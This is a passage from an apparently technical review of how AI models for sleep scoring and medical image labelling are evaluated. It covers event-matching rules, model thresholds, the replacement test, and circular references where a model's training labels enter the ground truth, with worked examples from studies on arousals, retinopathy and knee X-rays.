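For arousals and breathing events, the researchers must also decide when two marks refer to the same event. Kaneda and colleagues divide the time the two marks share by the total time they cover, and count a match if the result is at least 0.3. For example, if the reference has an arousal from second 10 to second 15 and the model marks seconds 12 to 20, the marks share 3 of the 10 seconds they cover, which is just enough for a match. If the model's mark started at second 13 instead, they would share only 2 of the 10 seconds, and the model would have one missed event and one false mark.

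This rule is stricter for short events. If both marks last d seconds and one is shifted by s seconds, the ratio is (d − s) / (d + s), which is at least 0.3 when s is at most 0.54 × d. The rule allows a shift of up to 1.6 seconds for a three-second arousal, 5.4 seconds for a ten-second apnea, and 16 seconds for a thirty-second apnea. The model in this study had an F1 of 0.82 on breathing events and 0.73 on arousals, and the matching rule may explain part of that gap.

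When raters mark only onsets, their marks can't be matched by overlap, so the study needs a time window. A wide window lets in accidental matches. If a patient has 30 arousals an hour at random times, a mark placed at random has about a 5% chance of falling within 3 seconds of one and a 22% chance of falling within 15 seconds. At 60 arousals an hour, the second figure is 39%, so a wide window would inflate scores most for the sickest patients.

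With a narrow matching window, a scorer who consistently marks events early or late can be counted as missing them. A model that always marks arousals two seconds late would match none of them at a tolerance of 1.5 seconds and all of them at 3 seconds. Researchers can base the window on how far apart the raters' marks for the same event usually are. They should set it before scoring any person or model, and also report results for a narrower and a wider window.

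### The model's threshold

A detection model usually gives a probability for each second or epoch, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an event. Kaneda and colleagues chose 0.3 for arousals and 0.7 for breathing events because these gave the smallest error in events per hour, so other thresholds might have matched more individual events. They also joined candidate arousals up to five seconds apart and dropped any shorter than three seconds.

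Strøm and colleagues show how much a confidence threshold can change a model's results. Their model stages sleep in people with Parkinson's disease or REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which sleepers act out their dreams. To diagnose the disorder, doctors need stretches that are certainly REM. When the model kept only epochs with a confidence of at least 0.8, 96% of its REM epochs matched the human record, but it found only 68% of the REM sleep. At 0.9, the figures were 98% and 53%. The stricter threshold lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.69, but it might be better for diagnosing REM sleep behaviour disorder.

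If researchers try many thresholds for a model on the test nights and report the best result, the model gets an advantage over human scorers, who have no such threshold to adjust. The researchers should set the threshold on other recordings.

Even a threshold chosen that way fits only the scorers it came from. Bakker and colleagues ran the same software with the same settings on all three datasets. In the first, it found 92% of the N3 epochs in the consensus, but only 60% of the epochs it labelled N3 were correct. In the third, it found only 66% of the consensus N3 epochs, but 92% of its N3 labels were correct. The researchers attribute most of this variation to differences between the scorers.

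### Matching events or counting them

A model can match events well and still give a misleading nightly count. For breathing events, Kaneda and colleagues report an F1 of 0.82 and no systematic error in events per hour, but errors for individual patients ranged up to about 15 events per hour in either direction. A patient with a true index of 14, which is mild apnea, could get a result anywhere from 0 to 29, just below the severe range.

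On the five nights that all four scorers had marked for breathing events, the same model found 94% of the consensus events, and 65% of its marks were correct. It therefore marked about 45% more events than the consensus did (0.94/0.65). The scorers' F1 values ranged from 0.84 to 0.89, and the model's was 0.77. Five nights are too few to show whether these results would hold more widely, and the researchers point out that the scorers marked these nights early in the project.

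Scorings with similar totals can also differ in structure. In the data that Strøm and colleagues used to develop their model, the human scorers and the model both found an average of about 396 minutes of sleep per night. But the scorers marked 146 stage changes a night and the model marked 128, because it tends to smooth over brief shifts. For a study of fragmented sleep, the number of stage changes matters more than total sleep time.

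### Leaving out contested epochs

Researchers sometimes score a model only where the experts agree. This always makes it look better, and it removes the human comparison.

Strøm and colleagues asked a second scorer, who saw neither the original scoring nor the model's, to rescore 31 nights. The model's kappa was 0.59 against the first scorer and 0.58 against the second, and the kappa between the two scorers was 0.54. On the epochs where the two scorers agreed, the model's kappa rose to 0.74.

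The scorers gave the same label to about 69% of epochs, so the last figure excludes nearly a third of the material. On the excluded epochs the model could match at most one of the two scorers, so no model could have averaged more than 84% accuracy against the pair across all epochs. Excluding them removes disagreements that the model could not have avoided. It also leaves no score between the two scorers to compare with the 0.74, because they agree on all the remaining epochs by definition. A third scorer would probably also have done better on the remaining epochs than on the full set.

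The choice of nights makes the other figures harder to interpret. The researchers picked 21 of the 31 because a version of the model had agreed poorly with the first scorer, with a kappa below 0.6. Some of those low values were due to chance, so the model would be expected to agree a little better with a new scorer. Its kappa was 0.55 with the second scorer, against 0.52 with the first. On the ten nights chosen for good agreement, the model's kappa fell from 0.75 with the first scorer to 0.65 with the second. The researchers recognise this as regression toward the mean and warn against using these nights to estimate how well scorers agree in general.

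A gentler version gives less weight to epochs on which scorers disagree, as Guillot and colleagues did with the Dreem data. Stephansen and colleagues weighted each epoch by the difference in vote share between its two most popular stages, so a five-to-one vote gets a weight of 0.67 and a three-to-three tie gets zero. With this weighting, the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 94%, while the total weight fell from 53,009 epochs to the equivalent of 36,032.

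Excluding epochs on which experts disagree tends to leave those that are easier to score. Vallat and Walker found that YASA scored 91% of epochs correctly in stable sleep but only 69% within 90 seconds of a stage change. Epochs on which all five experts agreed were mostly in stable sleep. People with more severe apnea change stage more often, so excluding contested epochs removes more of their nights. A study can report the score on agreed epochs as a supplement, but it should also report the score on all epochs, the share of epochs excluded, and how accurately a person outside the panel scores the agreed epochs.

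### The replacement test

Unlike the comparisons so far, the replacement test does not need a consensus. Researchers calculate how well the panel agrees, using Fleiss' kappa or the average kappa over all pairs of experts. They then replace one expert with the model, calculate the agreement again, and repeat this for each expert in turn. If agreement falls by more than the ordinary variation between patients could explain, the model does not score like a member of the panel. To estimate that variation, they resample whole nights, because epochs from the same night resemble one another. Developers of seizure detectors for newborns have used the test on recordings marked by three experts.

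For average pairwise kappa, the change has a simple form. Each member of a panel of n takes part in a fraction 2/n of all pairs, so

average change = (2/n) × (model's average kappa with the experts − experts' average kappa with each other)

Bakker and colleagues did not run this test, but they published both averages. For the panel of six, the change is 1/3 × (0.69 − 0.62), a rise of about 0.02. For the panel of twelve, it is 1/6 × (0.64 − 0.60), a rise of less than 0.01. The software would have passed on both panels.

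The formula also shows that a bad model is harder to detect in a large panel. Suppose experts have a kappa of 0.60 with each other and a model has 0.30 with them. Replacing an expert with the model lowers the panel's kappa by 0.20 in a panel of three, but by only 0.05 in a panel of twelve, which a study of a few nights could easily miss. A drop that is not statistically significant is therefore not evidence that the model is equivalent to an expert. Researchers need to decide beforehand how large a drop they would accept and show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

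The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025 for language models that label text, avoids the dilution by comparing the model with one person at a time. It leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model or that annotator better matches the remaining ones. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person, and it passes if, with that allowance, it does at least as well as half or more of the annotators. With five experts, a model can therefore pass while doing worse than the two best.

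Either test can show that a model's marks are about as close to the experts' marks as the experts' marks are to each other. A model that shares the panel's conventions will agree closely with the experts even if those conventions are mistaken, so neither test can show that the marks are right. The tests also can't show that clinicians would score better with the model's help.

A model can also pass by copying one expert. Suppose each pair of three experts has a kappa of 0.60, and a model reproduces expert A's marks exactly. Replacing A with the model leaves the panel's average kappa at 0.60. Replacing B or C raises it to 0.73, because the panel then has two identical scorers, whose kappa with each other is 1. The average over the three swaps is 0.69, so the model appears to improve the panel. No real model copies an expert this perfectly, but a model trained on a panel member's labels has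 the same kind of advantage.

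## Keeping the model's training labels out of the reference

A model that copies one panel member exactly is an extreme case, but almost every event-scoring model learns from someone's marks, and researchers often test it against marks from the same source. The test is then circular, because the model or its training data helped shape the labels that count as correct. This can happen when the training and reference labels share recordings or scorers, or when the AI's own output enters the reference. The usual precaution of testing on unseen recordings prevents only the overlap in recordings.

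### Shared recordings, shared scorers and the AI's own output

Shared recordings are the simplest problem. If the same nights appear in training and test data, the model can score well by memorizing them. Researchers prevent this by holding out part of the data before training, and they need to hold out whole patients because two nights from the same patient resemble each other. For example, Avram, Shwartz and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, kept all of a patient's eye scans, from both eyes and every visit, on the same side of the split.

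Overlap between the training and reference labels is harder to notice when the recordings are new and only the scorers are the same. For example, a technologist might mark an arousal at almost every leg movement, and a model trained on that person's records would learn to do the same. If the same technologist also scored the held-out nights, the model's extra arousals would match the reference and raise its score.

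If the same expert supplies the training labels and the held-out reference, the model's score rises when it copies the expert's consistent habits and falls when the expert makes random slips. Kraft and colleagues' main comparison had this weakness, since the same clinic supplied both the reference and the model's training labels.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) looked for this effect in three datasets of language examples written by crowd workers. It tested models on examples from workers who had not contributed to the training data, and found that in two of the datasets the models had partly learned the workers' own patterns. The paper suggests that the risk is greatest when a few people produce most of the examples. A few people also score most of a sleep clinic's archive. But a person's habits probably show more in writing a sentence than in marking an arousal, so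 the effect may be smaller in event scoring.

The AI's output can enter a reference when raters correct a draft from the model under test, when software settles ties between raters, or when a study accepts every case on which the model and a person agree. Holding out recordings does not prevent this, because the output enters the labels after training. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the suggestions raised the F1 scores of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama in this way, with Llama's rising from 0.44 to 0.79.

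The assisted labels also changed what the data seemed to show. Unassisted workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19.

Taking the draft from a different company's software only partly solves the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the reference, Llama's F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against labels from unassisted people. The two models' labels were closer to each other than either set was to the human majority's. A reference built from one program's draft can therefore favour another program too.

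### How the reference's errors change measured sensitivity

Statisticians who evaluate medical tests have worked out what happens when the reference itself makes mistakes. Let π again be the share of cases that are real events, Se_M and Sp_M the model's sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R those of the reference. For a model and a reference that make their errors independently, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give this formula:

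measured sensitivity = [π × Se_M × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_M) × (1 − Sp_R)] / [π × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R)]

The denominator is the share of cases that the reference marks, rightly or wrongly. The numerator is the share that both the reference and the model mark. If 30% of cases are real events and all four accuracy figures are 0.9, then

(0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74

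In 1,000 cases, the reference correctly marks 270 of the 300 real events and wrongly marks 70 non-events as events. The model marks 243 of those 270 and 7 of those 70, so it appears to miss 90 events. In 63 of these 90 cases, the model is right and the reference is wrong. The reference understates the model's sensitivity more as events become rarer. If only 5% of cases are real events, the same error rates give a measured sensitivity of 0.36.

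Now take a model that copies the reference's errors. Its true sensitivity and specificity are also 0.9, but it marks exactly the same 340 cases as the reference, so its measured sensitivity is 1.0. For models between these extremes, Subtil and colleagues add a second term to the formula:

added sensitivity = [π × ξ + (1 − π) × ε] / [π × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R)]

ξ is the covariance between the model's and the reference's marks on real events, and ε is their covariance on non-events. In this example, each covariance is 0.09 times the correlation between their errors. The model's true sensitivity is 0.9 in every row of the table.

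| Correlation between errors | Measured sensitivity | Sensitivity after the standard correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

The standard correction calculates a test's true sensitivity and specificity from the measured figures when the reference's own sensitivity and specificity are known. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives it step by step and gives an example in which a measured sensitivity of 0.76 becomes 0.91. The correction assumes that the test and the reference make independent errors, which Sherwin considers reasonable when they work by different mechanisms. A model trained on the reference expert's own records clearly doesn't meet that condition, because it learned from that expert's judgments.

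In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated the case in the table's top row, with 0.9 throughout and 30% prevalence, and the correction recovered the true values. When they simulated correlated errors, the correction failed. This failure is dangerous because it can go unnoticed. In the table, a corrected sensitivity of 1.28 is obviously impossible, but at a correlation of 0.25 the corrected figure is a believable 0.99. Event scoring has a further difficulty, since nobody knows a sleep expert's sensitivity against the rulebook.

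Even a moderate correlation between a test's errors and the reference's errors can make the test look much better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference misses half of infected patients and its errors on those patients have a correlation of 0.4 with the test's. A test that detects 80% of cases then appears to detect 96%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, concludes that independent reference errors usually lead to underestimates of accuracy and strongly correlated ones to overestimates.

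Foody also simulates a classifier that is right in 50% of cases, no better than a coin toss. The reference is wrong in 30% of cases, and the classifier is wrong in all of those too. They therefore agree on 80% of cases, the 50% that both get right and the 30% that both get wrong.

### One night scored against two references

Shared habits can also reverse the result of a study of AI assistance. Suppose a recording has 100 candidate arousals, 60 of them clear and 40 borderline. An expert whose records trained the model marks all the clear ones and 30 of the borderline ones. A consensus of outside raters includes all the clear ones but only 10 of the expert's 30 borderline ones. That leaves 20 borderline events that only the expert's reference includes and 10 that neither includes.

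A participant scores the night alone, the model scores it, and the participant scores it with the model's help. All three scorings include the 60 clear events, so they differ only in the borderline ones.

| | Clear (60) | Borderline, in both references (10) | Borderline, expert only (20) | Borderline, in neither (10) | Total marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70 |
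| Model | 60 | 8 | 17 | 3 | 88 |
| Person with AI | 60 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 85 |

The model has learned the expert's tendency to accept borderline events, and it marks 17 of the 20 events that only the expert accepts. The participant working alone marks one of them. The column totals give the number of matches with each reference, from which the F1 scores are calculated.

| | Marks | Matches with expert (90) | Matches with consensus (70) | F1 against expert | F1 against consensus |
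|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 68 | 67 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Model | 88 | 85 | 68 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Person with AI | 85 | 82 | 69 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The AI's help raises the participant's F1 by 0.09 when the participant's marks are scored against the expert, but lowers it by 0.07 when the same marks are scored against the consensus. With the AI, the participant made 15 more marks, of which 14 match the expert and 2 match the consensus.

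Testing on a new night would not reveal this, since the expert would mark borderline events there as well. The benefit ratio would not reveal it either. It looks excellent against the expert, at 0.83, and is still 0.69 against the consensus. The second ratio is positive only because it divides one negative number by another, since the person lost accuracy and the AI scored below the unaided person.

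The consensus could still be wrong in this example. If the 20 disputed events fit the rulebook and the outside raters have all learned to overlook them, the AI did help. The expert's record can't show whether this is the case, because the model learned to score borderline events from that record.

### When agreement with the model settles the answer

A study of eye screening in Thailand showed how much difference it makes when a model helps build its own reference. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared a Google model with the screening programme's regular graders on 25,326 photographs of the retina, looking for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Having specialists grade every photograph would have taken too long, so where the model and the regular grader agreed,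 their shared grade became the reference. Retinal specialists settled the disagreements that involved possible referrals, and also graded a random 5% of the photographs on which the two had agreed.

By this reference, the model detected 96.8% of the cases that needed referral and the graders 73.4%. But the specialists had confirmed only 96.2% of the agreed grades they checked. The remaining 3.8% sounds small, but in more than 20,000 agreed photographs it amounts to several hundred on which the model and the grader were wrong together. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues extrapolated from the sample to all the agreed photographs:

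| Cases needing referral | Model | Regular graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, agreed grades accepted | 0.968 | 0.734 |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 0.862 | 0.611 |
| Specificity, agreed grades accepted | 0.956 | 0.980 |
| Specificity, adjusted | 0.934 | 0.959 |

After the adjustment, the model's lead over the graders grew slightly, from 23 to 25 percentage points, but its share of missed cases rose from about 3% to 14%. Either set of figures would have led to the same choice between the model and the graders. However, the paper's abstract gives the unadjusted figures, which would have badly misled anyone estimating how many patients the programme would miss.

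The study also left out 4,595 photographs that the model, the grader or both had judged too poor to grade. The researchers concede that this may have inflated the model's measured performance. The equivalent in sleep scoring would be to drop the epochs that the software flags as unreadable.

Statisticians call this procedure discrepant analysis, and Subtil and colleagues report that most of the literature and the US Food and Drug Administration reject it. Their equations show that its accuracy depends on how the errors are correlated. In the earlier example, with 30% prevalence and sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 throughout, suppose a third, independent test of the same quality settles disagreements. If all errors are independent, the measured sensitivity is 0.90, which is correct, compared with 0.74 from a single imperfect reference. If the errors of the model and the first reference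 have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.95. If the model copies the first reference's errors, the two never disagree, so the third test is never used and the measured sensitivity is 1.0. The method is therefore least reliable when the model was trained on the labels of the person it is compared with.

### A model that agreed equally with insiders and outsiders

Shared scorers do not always give a model an advantage. Avram and colleagues trained a model to detect an advanced form of retinal atrophy, using 3,883 three-dimensional eye scans labelled by three graders at an Israeli reading centre. The model's area under the curve is the probability that it gives a scan with atrophy a higher score than one without, and 0.5 is chance. It was 0.97 on held-out patients from the same collection and 0.88 on 964 scans from Texas labelled by graders at an American reading centre.

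The fall may have occurred because the model had learned the Israeli graders' habits, or because the two collections of scans differed in patients, scanner settings and rules for excluding other eye diseases. To study the graders' effect, the researchers had the Israeli graders label 200 of the Texas scans, so that both groups had labeled the same images. The model's kappa was 0.57 with one group and 0.56 with the other, and the two groups' kappa with each other was 0.65.

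If the model had learned the Israeli graders' habits, it should have agreed with them more. Avram and colleagues still name disagreement between graders as a plausible cause of the lower score in Texas. Their comparison suggests the scans are a more likely cause, since the model did no better on the Texas images when its own trainers supplied the labels. But with 200 scans, the confidence intervals ran from about 0.42 to 0.70, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of 0.1.

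A second clue comes from a rival model trained on labels from graders at the same American centre that labelled the Texas scans, which gave it the shared-scorer advantage. On patients with the type of disease it was trained for, its area under the curve was 0.85, against 0.87 for the Israeli-trained model. This is a weak test because the models also differed in design and amount of training data.

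The task itself may explain the result, because the graders answered one yes-or-no question per scan and the definition of the atrophy includes a minimum width of 250 micrometres for two of its three signs. Scoring arousals leaves far more to individual judgement, and experts' counts for the same nights differ threefold. An arousal model therefore has more of its scorers' habits to learn, but whether a particular model has learned them would need to be tested.

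### When a consensus has trained the model

A consensus can also supply the training labels, which reduces any one scorer's influence on the model. *RobustSleepNet* (2021), which introduced the sleep-staging model of that name, compared this with training on a single scorer's labels, using the Dreem recordings. Training on the consensus of the four best scorers raised the average F1 by 4% when the models were trained on patients' nights and by 2.5% when they were trained on healthy volunteers' nights. The models trained on the weakest scorer's labels did worst.

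Training on a panel's consensus makes for a better model, but that consensus is then no longer an independent reference. Voting doesn't remove the conventions that panel members share, and the model learns them as readily as it would learn one person's habits. If the same panel then scores the test nights, the model gets credit for those conventions, and a participant from elsewhere loses points for not sharing them. In the constructed example, a model trained on the outside raters' consensus would learn to leave out the 20 disputed events. It would then score higher than the expert on any new night that the same raters scored, whether or not such events fit the rulebook.

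A leave-one-out consensus does not make the reference independent of the model's training, because the model has learned from the whole panel, including the scorers who remain in the consensus. The model therefore has an advantage over any human scorer whose habits differ from the panel's.

The same thing can happen more slowly without any training on the consensus. Each time developers check a model against a consensus, change a setting and keep the version with the higher score, the model moves a little closer to that panel's judgments. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI systems that grade clinical text in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. They warn that a sealed test set is no longer independent once its results guide revisions, and that replacing some of the cases does not by itself prevent this.

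A public dataset may already be part of a model's training data. Anyone can download the Dreem recordings, for example, and *RobustSleepNet* shows that developers do train on them. A team that plans to use them as a second reference for a new sleep stager should first check whether the model, or an earlier model it was built from, was trained on them.

### New raters, a second reference and a record of each label's origin

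The most direct remedy is to have the reference scored by people who did not contribute to the training labels. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* recommends using different annotators for training and test sets, and the same advice applies to sleep technologists. The new raters should come from a site other than the training clinic and, like any reference raters, score without seeing the model's marks.

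Collecting new recordings at another site is useful, but it changes the patients and equipment along with the raters, so a drop in the model's score can't be traced to any one of them. Avram and colleagues isolated the effect of the raters by having both groups score the same recordings. A workable design for an arousal study would take 30 to 50 nights that the training clinic has already scored, have at least three outside raters score them again, and report every result against both references. Both groups should follow the same written protocol, or the comparison will measure differences between protocols.

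A model will usually score lower against reference labels from outside scorers, but the participants may too, so comparing the two is more informative than the model's score alone. If the model's score drops much more than theirs, or the effect of assistance changes sign as in the constructed example, the training clinic's habits probably account for part of the original result. If the ranking and the size of the benefit stay about the same, shared scorers are an unlikely explanation for that result.

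Overall agreement can hide the effect, so the study should also compare agreement for each event type or stage. In the rescoring study by Strøm and colleagues, the model's overall kappa was almost the same with the original scorer as with the new one, but on deep sleep (N3) the original scorer agreed more closely with the model than with the new scorer. A study of N3 would need to investigate that difference regardless of the overall kappa.

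If a full second reference is too expensive, the study can at least check a sample of the undisputed cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of agreements whenever disagreements trigger further review, because both sides may have made the same error. The reviewers should not know what the AI decided. In event scoring, the sample has to include stretches where neither the person nor the model marked anything, because any arousals they both missed will be in those stretches. Five per cent of a night is 48 epochs, which an experienced scorer could review in a few minutes.

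None of these checks is possible unless someone knows where the labels came from. For every recording, the researchers should keep:

- who scored it, at which site and when
- which edition of the manual and which optional rules the scorer followed
- whether the scorer began from an automatic draft, and from which software and version
- whether that scorer, site or recording contributed to the training of any model in the study

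The third item is easy to overlook in clinical archives. A record may carry a technologist's name even though it began as a program's output, as the ten Sleep Revolution scorings did. A model tested against such records gets credit for resembling the older program.

Buyers of commercial software often cannot see its training data. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise hospitals to ask vendors where their training labels came from. If the vendor will not say, the hospital cannot rule out that they include its own past scorings or those of the proposed reference raters. In that case, raters at a site that has never shared data with the vendor are the safest choice.

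## How the choice of reference changed the results of assistance studies

In the constructed example, a participant's score rose when measured against the expert whose records had trained the AI and fell when measured against outside raters. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers have to score the same people against two references and publish both results. Kraft and colleagues did this for arousals, and another team has done it for knee X-rays.

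### Eight scorers and two part-nights

The eight participants in the arousal study were professional sleep scorers with at least four years of experience. Many other experts declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that their knowledge would become public. Those who agreed may be friendlier to AI than the profession as a whole.

Kraft and colleagues developed the model from 113 nights recorded at the German clinic in 2021 and 2022. About five professionals had scored these nights during routine care, one person per night. The team kept 14 nights for testing and ranked them by how well the model matched the clinic's marks. They used the top-ranked night to train the participants and four of the next six for the experiment, because they wanted a model that people could learn from. The model's F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.85 across the 14 nights, and it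 was 0.73 and 0.72 on the two that participants also scored unaided. The results therefore come from nights on which the model matched the clinic's marks fairly well.

Participants scored each recording only up to 1 a.m., about three hours of sleep. They scored two recordings by hand and then reviewed them with the AI. For one of these two, the screen also showed the model's confidence and which signals had influenced each proposal.

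### A gain against the clinic and none against the consensus

In these two part-nights, about six hours in total, the clinic's record has 160 arousals, or about 27 per hour of recording. The consensus, which merges the clinic's record with the participants' unaided marks, has 76, or about 13 per hour.

| Average per scorer | Marks | Matches with clinic (160) | F1 against clinic | Matches with consensus (76) | F1 against consensus |
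|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 107 | 58 | 0.42 | 51 | 0.57 |
| Person with AI | 154 | 88 | 0.56 | 64 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 210 | 130 | 0.70 | 73 | 0.51 |

Measured against the clinic's record, all eight participants did better with the AI, by 0.02 to 0.32. The average gain was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.20). The p-value of 0.012 is the lowest the researchers' test can give with eight people.

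Measured against the consensus, the average change with assistance was 0.003 (interval −0.030 to 0.037, p = 0.92). Three participants improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. The participant who was most accurate without assistance by this reference fell from 0.70 to 0.61 with it. The AI's score went from the highest of the three to the lowest, although the difference from the people's scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

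The two confidence intervals do not overlap, so the contrast is more than one result narrowly reaching significance and the other narrowly missing it. With eight people and two part-nights, though, the contrast could still differ in another sample.

Like Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha among the nine scorers was only 0.11, partly because Kraft and colleagues left out the stretches that nobody had marked. But some pairs agreed less than chance would predict, and the clinic's record had "fair" or better agreement with only one participant. Given such low agreement, the large difference between the two references is not surprising, and there is reason for caution about both.

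### What the participants added

The AI's proposals led participants to add marks and almost never to remove any. Half of the participants deleted nothing on the recording with explanations, and only one deleted anything on the other recording. The average total rose by 47 marks, of which about 30 matched the clinic's record and 13 matched the consensus.

Adding marks raises F1 only if the share of them that match the reference is more than half the current F1. Against the consensus, participants started at an F1 of 0.57, so more than 28% of the added marks had to match. Only 27% did, so the added marks lowered F1. Against the clinic, participants started at 0.42, so more than 21% had to match. The share that matched was 64%, so the added marks raised F1.

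At least 17 of the added marks per person therefore matched events that the clinic had counted as arousals and the consensus had not. Whether the AI helped depends mostly on whether these events are arousals.

Kraft and colleagues conclude that, judged against the consensus, participants on average could not tell the model's correct proposals from its incorrect ones. One participant, scorer 5, went from 212 marks to 311, which is four times the number in the consensus, and said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly.

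The choice of reference matters just as much for the arousal count. Participants averaged 107 arousals alone and 154 with the AI, so the AI moved them towards the clinic's 160 and away from the consensus's 76. The merging procedure behind the consensus undercounts arousals, so the nine scorers' average of 113 is a fairer comparison. Against that average, participants' counts were 5% too low alone and 36% too high with the AI.

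Even with the clinic's labels as the reference, the improvement in counts was uncertain. In Kraft and colleagues' study, a count accuracy score, on which 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.72 to 0.82 on the recording with explanations and from 0.73 to 0.78 on the other, but neither change was statistically significant.

### The effect of the model's threshold

The model proposed an arousal wherever its confidence exceeded 0.11. Kraft and colleagues chose this low threshold on the training data to maximise F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. They reasoned that a clinician can reject a false proposal but may never notice a missed event. However, participants accepted many doubtful proposals, which weakened this argument.

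Raising the AI's threshold to 0.29, which gives the best F1 against the clinic's record, increases its F1 against the consensus from 0.51 to 0.59. This moves it from below the average person to slightly above. The researchers present this as an illustration because they found the higher threshold using the test recordings.

The threshold also affects the comparison between people with and without the AI. A model with a threshold of 0.29 would have proposed fewer events, and a larger share would probably have matched the consensus. The AI might then have also improved participants' results when measured against the consensus. Nobody tested this, so the finding of no gain applies to a model set to propose too many events. Four of the eight participants asked for a higher threshold, some because false proposals slowed them down.

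### How fair the consensus is to the AI

The consensus includes the participants' unaided marks, so it favours people working alone. Participants kept nearly all of those marks after seeing the AI's proposals, so the bias comes mainly from events that a participant left out at first.

Suppose four of the nine scorers mark an event, so a majority vote rejects it. One of the other five then sees the AI's proposal, agrees with it and adds the event. The addition counts as a false mark, even though the new opinion would have given the event a fifth vote.

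A fairly small bias of this kind could hide a benefit. If six more of each participant's 47 added marks had matched the consensus, the average F1 with the AI would have been about 0.05 higher. A leave-one-out consensus would show whether this happened, but Kraft and colleagues used one consensus for everyone. They acknowledge the problem and recommend independent expert panels for future studies.

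The consensus also slightly favours the AI, because the clinic's record supplied one of the nine votes. The panel is therefore not independent of the participants or of the model's training labels.

Kraft and colleagues chose the clinic's labels for their main tests in advance, which protects against picking the more favourable reference after seeing the results. The labels are still not independent of the model, which learned from them, and the researchers themselves consider the consensus more suitable for claims about objective correctness. The main tests therefore show only whether the AI moves scorers towards the clinic's labels.

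The researchers also used only the clinic's labels to test whether explanations help. In the review after manual scoring, participants with explanations came about 30% closer to the AI's own F1 than participants without them. Explanations led participants to add more marks, and a model trained on the clinic's labels will tend to propose marks that match those labels. The two conditions also used different recordings.

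### Is moving towards one standard a benefit?

Kraft and colleagues argue that if the AI draws scorers towards one clearly specified clinical standard, a patient's result depends less on who scores the night. They therefore consider careful curation of the training labels especially important, and think scorers should harmonise their standards before clinics deploy such tools widely.

The participants' totals support the claim about consistency without relying on any reference. The seven scorers other than scorer 5 marked between 48 and 124 arousals alone and between 112 and 162 with the AI, so the ratio of the highest total to the lowest fell from 2.6 to 1.4. This is a real improvement for a clinic that follows patients over years or a trial that pools several sites.

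But it is hard to call the clinic's labels a clearly specified standard. They combine the habits of about five people who each scored different nights, and no document explains how those people settled doubtful cases. The model's low threshold also makes it mark about 30% more events than the clinic did. One participant was surprised to see it mark arousals while the patient was awake, which the scoring manual does not allow. Scorers who follow the model may therefore become consistent in ways that the clinic did not intend and the manual does not support.

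Scorers can also become more consistent by doing less of the work. On one recording where the AI's proposals were visible from the start, scorer 5 checked only those proposals, skipped everything in between and finished in five minutes. Scorer 5's total was closer to the clinic's count than any other participant's on that recording. When the reference and the model score events in similar ways, scorers can match the reference by accepting the model's output, so the comparison cannot show whether they are still exercising judgement.

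The case for alignment would be stronger if a panel first agreed on a written standard, relabelled the training nights by it and trained the model on the new labels. Aligning scorers with that model would then move them towards decisions the panel had made deliberately.

### Fifty knee X-rays and two sets of labels

A study of X-rays separates the effect of changing the labels from the effect of changing which cases count. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged all the images twice, once with an AI and once without, in random order and at least 28 days apart. In the AI session, students made their own decision first, then saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a heat map, and could change their decision.

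The 50 images came from a public repository that grades knees from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). The researchers left out images graded 1 (doubtful). By the repository's labels, 25 of the images showed osteoarthritis and 25 did not. The AI was trained on other images from the same repository. The researchers chose the images so that the AI would be right on exactly 35, because they wanted to see how people handle an assistant that makes mistakes.

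Against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it (p = 0.002).

The researchers then had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images again. The three worked independently, without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's answers or the students' decisions. When they disagreed on whether a knee had osteoarthritis, they settled the grade in a meeting. They put 23 of the 50 images in grade 1, which fits neither "yes" nor "no".

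The main analysis left out those 23 images. On the remaining 27, accuracy was 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.178). Both percentages are high largely because 21 of the 27 images showed osteoarthritis, so a student who always answered "yes" would have scored 77.8%.

### Where the students' gain came from

Baltay and colleagues repeated the analysis with different combinations of images and labels. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a correct answer with the AI divided by the odds without it, so a value above 1 means the AI helped.

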